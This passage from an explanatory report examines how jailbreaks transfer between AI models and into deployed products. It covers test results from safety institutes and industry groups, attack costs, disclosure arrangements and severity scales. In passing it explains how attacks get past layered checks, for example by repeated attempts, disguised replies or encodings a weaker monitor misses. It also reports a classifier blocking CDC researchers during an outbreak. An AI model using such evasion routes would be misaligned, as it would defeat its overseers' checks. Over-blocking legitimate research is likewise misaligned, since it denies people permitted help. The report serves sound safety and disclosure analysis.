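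People and automated attackers may also find different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues point out that attacks computed from a model's parameters can find unnatural but effective inputs that people often miss. But Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in their automated search. GPT-Red discovered a strategy that was new to OpenAI, imitating the target's own reasoning, but people in the competition also used that type of attack.

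The strongest evidence for automated attackers concerns prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for harmful content and on multi-turn attacks, where Li and colleagues' human red-teamers did best. No published study has yet compared people and a current attacker model at jailbreaking the same recent models with equal time, access and number of attempts.

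## Transfer in deployed products: official tests and public reports

Many of the experiments so far tested attacks on a model by itself, or with its developer's filters switched off. Most people use a model through a product, whose filters and monitoring may stop an attack that transfers between the models themselves.

### What a product adds to a model

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* in 2025. The report covers safeguards in the model itself, such as training it to refuse, and in the system around it. Anthropic, for example, protects Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. It also restricts access and monitors past use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a similar combination of training,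 blocking and monitoring.

An attack on such a product has to get past each check in turn:

chance of success = chance of passing the input check × chance that the model then complies × chance that the harmful reply passes the output check

Suppose an attack found on another developer's model works on 70% of requests sent to the target model without any checks. If the product's input check lets through half of the prompts and its output check lets through a fifth of the harmful replies, the attack works on 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 7% of requests to the product. Disguising the request does little to get a harmful reply past the output check, because that check is applied to the reply itself, but an attacker may also ask for a disguised reply.

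Monitoring makes it harder to repeat an attack. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, but only a 23% chance if the developer closes the account after five attempts. Attackers can open new accounts, but the limit still hinders an automated search that needs dozens of queries more than someone reusing a finished attack.

Developers can also patch a product, so a transfer rate measured on it may soon be out of date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

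Stricter filters block more harmless requests. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, with a wider margin than for earlier models. Constantin (2026) reports in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Claude blocked requests from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak.

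### How much effort a successful attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests, including attacks on leading companies' safeguards. The institute found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work for many different requests) for every system it tested, but it doesn't claim that any one attack worked on every company's system.

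The institute's experts took much longer to break some systems than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies gives rough times for some of these comparisons.

| Comparison | Easier to break | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent systems from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
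| One system, by type of request | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". For example, the ten minutes in the first row leave out the work of inventing the attack, because the experts broke the older system with one that was already public. For the newer system, they had to develop their own. The 40-fold increase therefore partly reflects the failure of known attacks. That is a gain against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but the figure overstates how much harder the newer system would be for someone who always starts from scratch.

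The institute attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safety training, real-time monitoring and quick fixes. It found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness in the 2025 Gray Swan competition, about the same as in the 2026 one. Investment is a plausible explanation, particularly because one system could be strong against biological misuse and weak elsewhere, which general capability can't explain. But the institute didn't compare otherwise identical systems that had received different amounts of investment.

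Greater capability in the main model can even help an attacker. If the main model understands a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't, the attacker can use it to get past the monitor.

The institute has seen much less progress with open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host.

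*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker using the group's automated toolkit would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI estimates that jailbreaking them with the toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

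The price for the two strongest models is thus at least 240 times the price for Grok, and possibly much more, because $14,000 is only a lower bound. But these prices apply to one toolkit. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's chief executive, Gleave, report that a universal jailbreak has elicited help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. On some models, expert attackers also found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the low-effort attacker that FAR.AI assumes.

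Because safeguards vary between products, an attacker who only wants an answer can use the least protected product capable of giving it, and has less need for an attack that transfers. Transfer matters more when the best-protected product can do something the others can't, or when the attacker can't choose the target, as in an attack on a company's email agent.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models. In reports from November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker who made 20 would have a 69% chance of at least one success on Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance on GPT-6.2 Astra. Even the lower rate gives limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

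### Public jailbreaks against Chinese and American models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested whether jailbreaks that anyone can find online work on models from different countries. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents based on leading American models.

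TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. The 94% falls just outside the first range, probably because the two accounts use different measures, but this difference is tiny compared with the gap between DeepSeek and the American models. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights. This can be true only of the open-weight models, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4.

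CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a later test in more detail. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and sent them to each model with and without a jailbreak. It reported the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. CAISI used other models to judge whether each reply fully complied, and a separate score measured how much relevant detail the reply contained.

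GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, fully complied with few of the requests, with or without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits for software flaws and had no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models.

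CAISI chose the best jailbreak separately for each model, so its results show whether any of the 30 works on a model, but not whether the same one works on several. Picking the best of many attacks can also exaggerate success. If all 30 jailbreaks worked 10% of the time, independently, the luckiest would succeed on about 22% of requests in a test of 30 requests. Choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another avoids this. CAISI says it did so in its tests of hidden instructions, but doesn't say so for its jailbreak tests.

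The assessment also compared American products with Chinese models. CAISI tested Claude and GPT-5.5 with the filters the public encounters, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without added filters, as someone who had downloaded them might. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get, but we can't tell from it which developer trained its model better. Z.ai's own service might have done better or worse.

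None of the 31 public attacks with hidden instructions worked on GLM-5.2, but new ones did. When CAISI's automated attacker searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American models. Kurakin and colleagues' much stronger attackers later succeeded in 92–99% of scenarios against its successor, GLM-5.3.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused every harmful request made plainly, but low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak, written for the previous DeepSeek model, worked on V4-Pro unchanged. This is transfer between two generations of one developer's models, and it suggests that DeepSeek had not trained V4-Pro against an attack it could have found online.

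### Claims about attacks that work on every company's models

Companies and individuals also announce jailbreaks that work on several developers' models, often with too little detail to show what transferred. Constantin, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in July 2026 that researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. Success rates reached 88%, and no model was fully resistant.

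This is evidence that gradually steering a conversation works on products from three developers, but not that any particular text transfers, because the person steering responds to what each chatbot writes. The 88% is a maximum, so the rates for other models could be far lower. "Information about biological weapons" can mean anything from textbook history to practical help. The UK institute warns that even its own compliance scores don't measure whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

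The same month, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that worked on all models, and withheld it. Keeping a dangerous method private is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell whether one text worked everywhere or Pliny adapted an idea to each model, or how many attempts it took. The UK institute also keeps its attacks private, but it explains how it counts a success, reports how long its experts needed and works with the developers on fixes. An independent tester could check Pliny's claim in the same way without publishing the technique.

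In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduced an interview with Matt Fredrikson of Gray Swan about jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that "transferred straight to frontier systems". CyberScoop's summary doesn't include model names or success rates. The description fits the gibberish suffixes of 2023, which Fredrikson helped develop and which worked far better on GPT-3.5 than on Claude 2, so the summary is weak evidence about today's products.

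### Who needs to know about a shared flaw

When one jailbreak works on several companies' products, each company needs to know, because it can fix only its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that current arrangements make it difficult to inform them all. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. These agreements don't clearly allow someone who reports a jailbreak to one company to warn another.

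Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no confidentiality agreement and allows researchers to report the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

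Developers can also warn one another through an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum brokered among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the agreement heavily and the Forum to publish how much they use it, since a signed agreement doesn't show that members are passing on warnings. Gray Swan's 2026 competition shared attacks more narrowly, giving each developer only those that had succeeded against its own models or open-weight ones.

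Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would check a reported jailbreak, rate its severity, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The researcher who reported the jailbreak would keep it confidential for a limited period while the developers fixed their products, and could then publish it with credit. A first step is FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several American universities released in July 2026 to send reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

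This plan's publication deadline gives developers time to fix a flaw, but nobody can patch every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. If a jailbreak affects both a closed product and an open-weight model, publishing it after the closed product is fixed still exposes the open-weight model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would reduce that risk by keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and letting researchers describe their work only at a high level.

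### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Uncertainty about how severe a jailbreak is can disrupt access to a model. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't separate users by citizenship, and restored it on July 1. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the jailbreak as narrow and alleged.

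Anthropic then published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how easily someone who knows it can turn it into a working attack
- how easily attackers can find it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do is rated CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been rated severe, but the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

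Unlike the four properties, 0din's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and companies' products a jailbreak works on, and assigns a higher severity when there are more of them. A clearinghouse needs this information to decide whom to warn, though a company may not need it to decide what to fix first in its own product.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the scale rates jailbreaks by the capability they give attackers, their scope and how easy they are to use.
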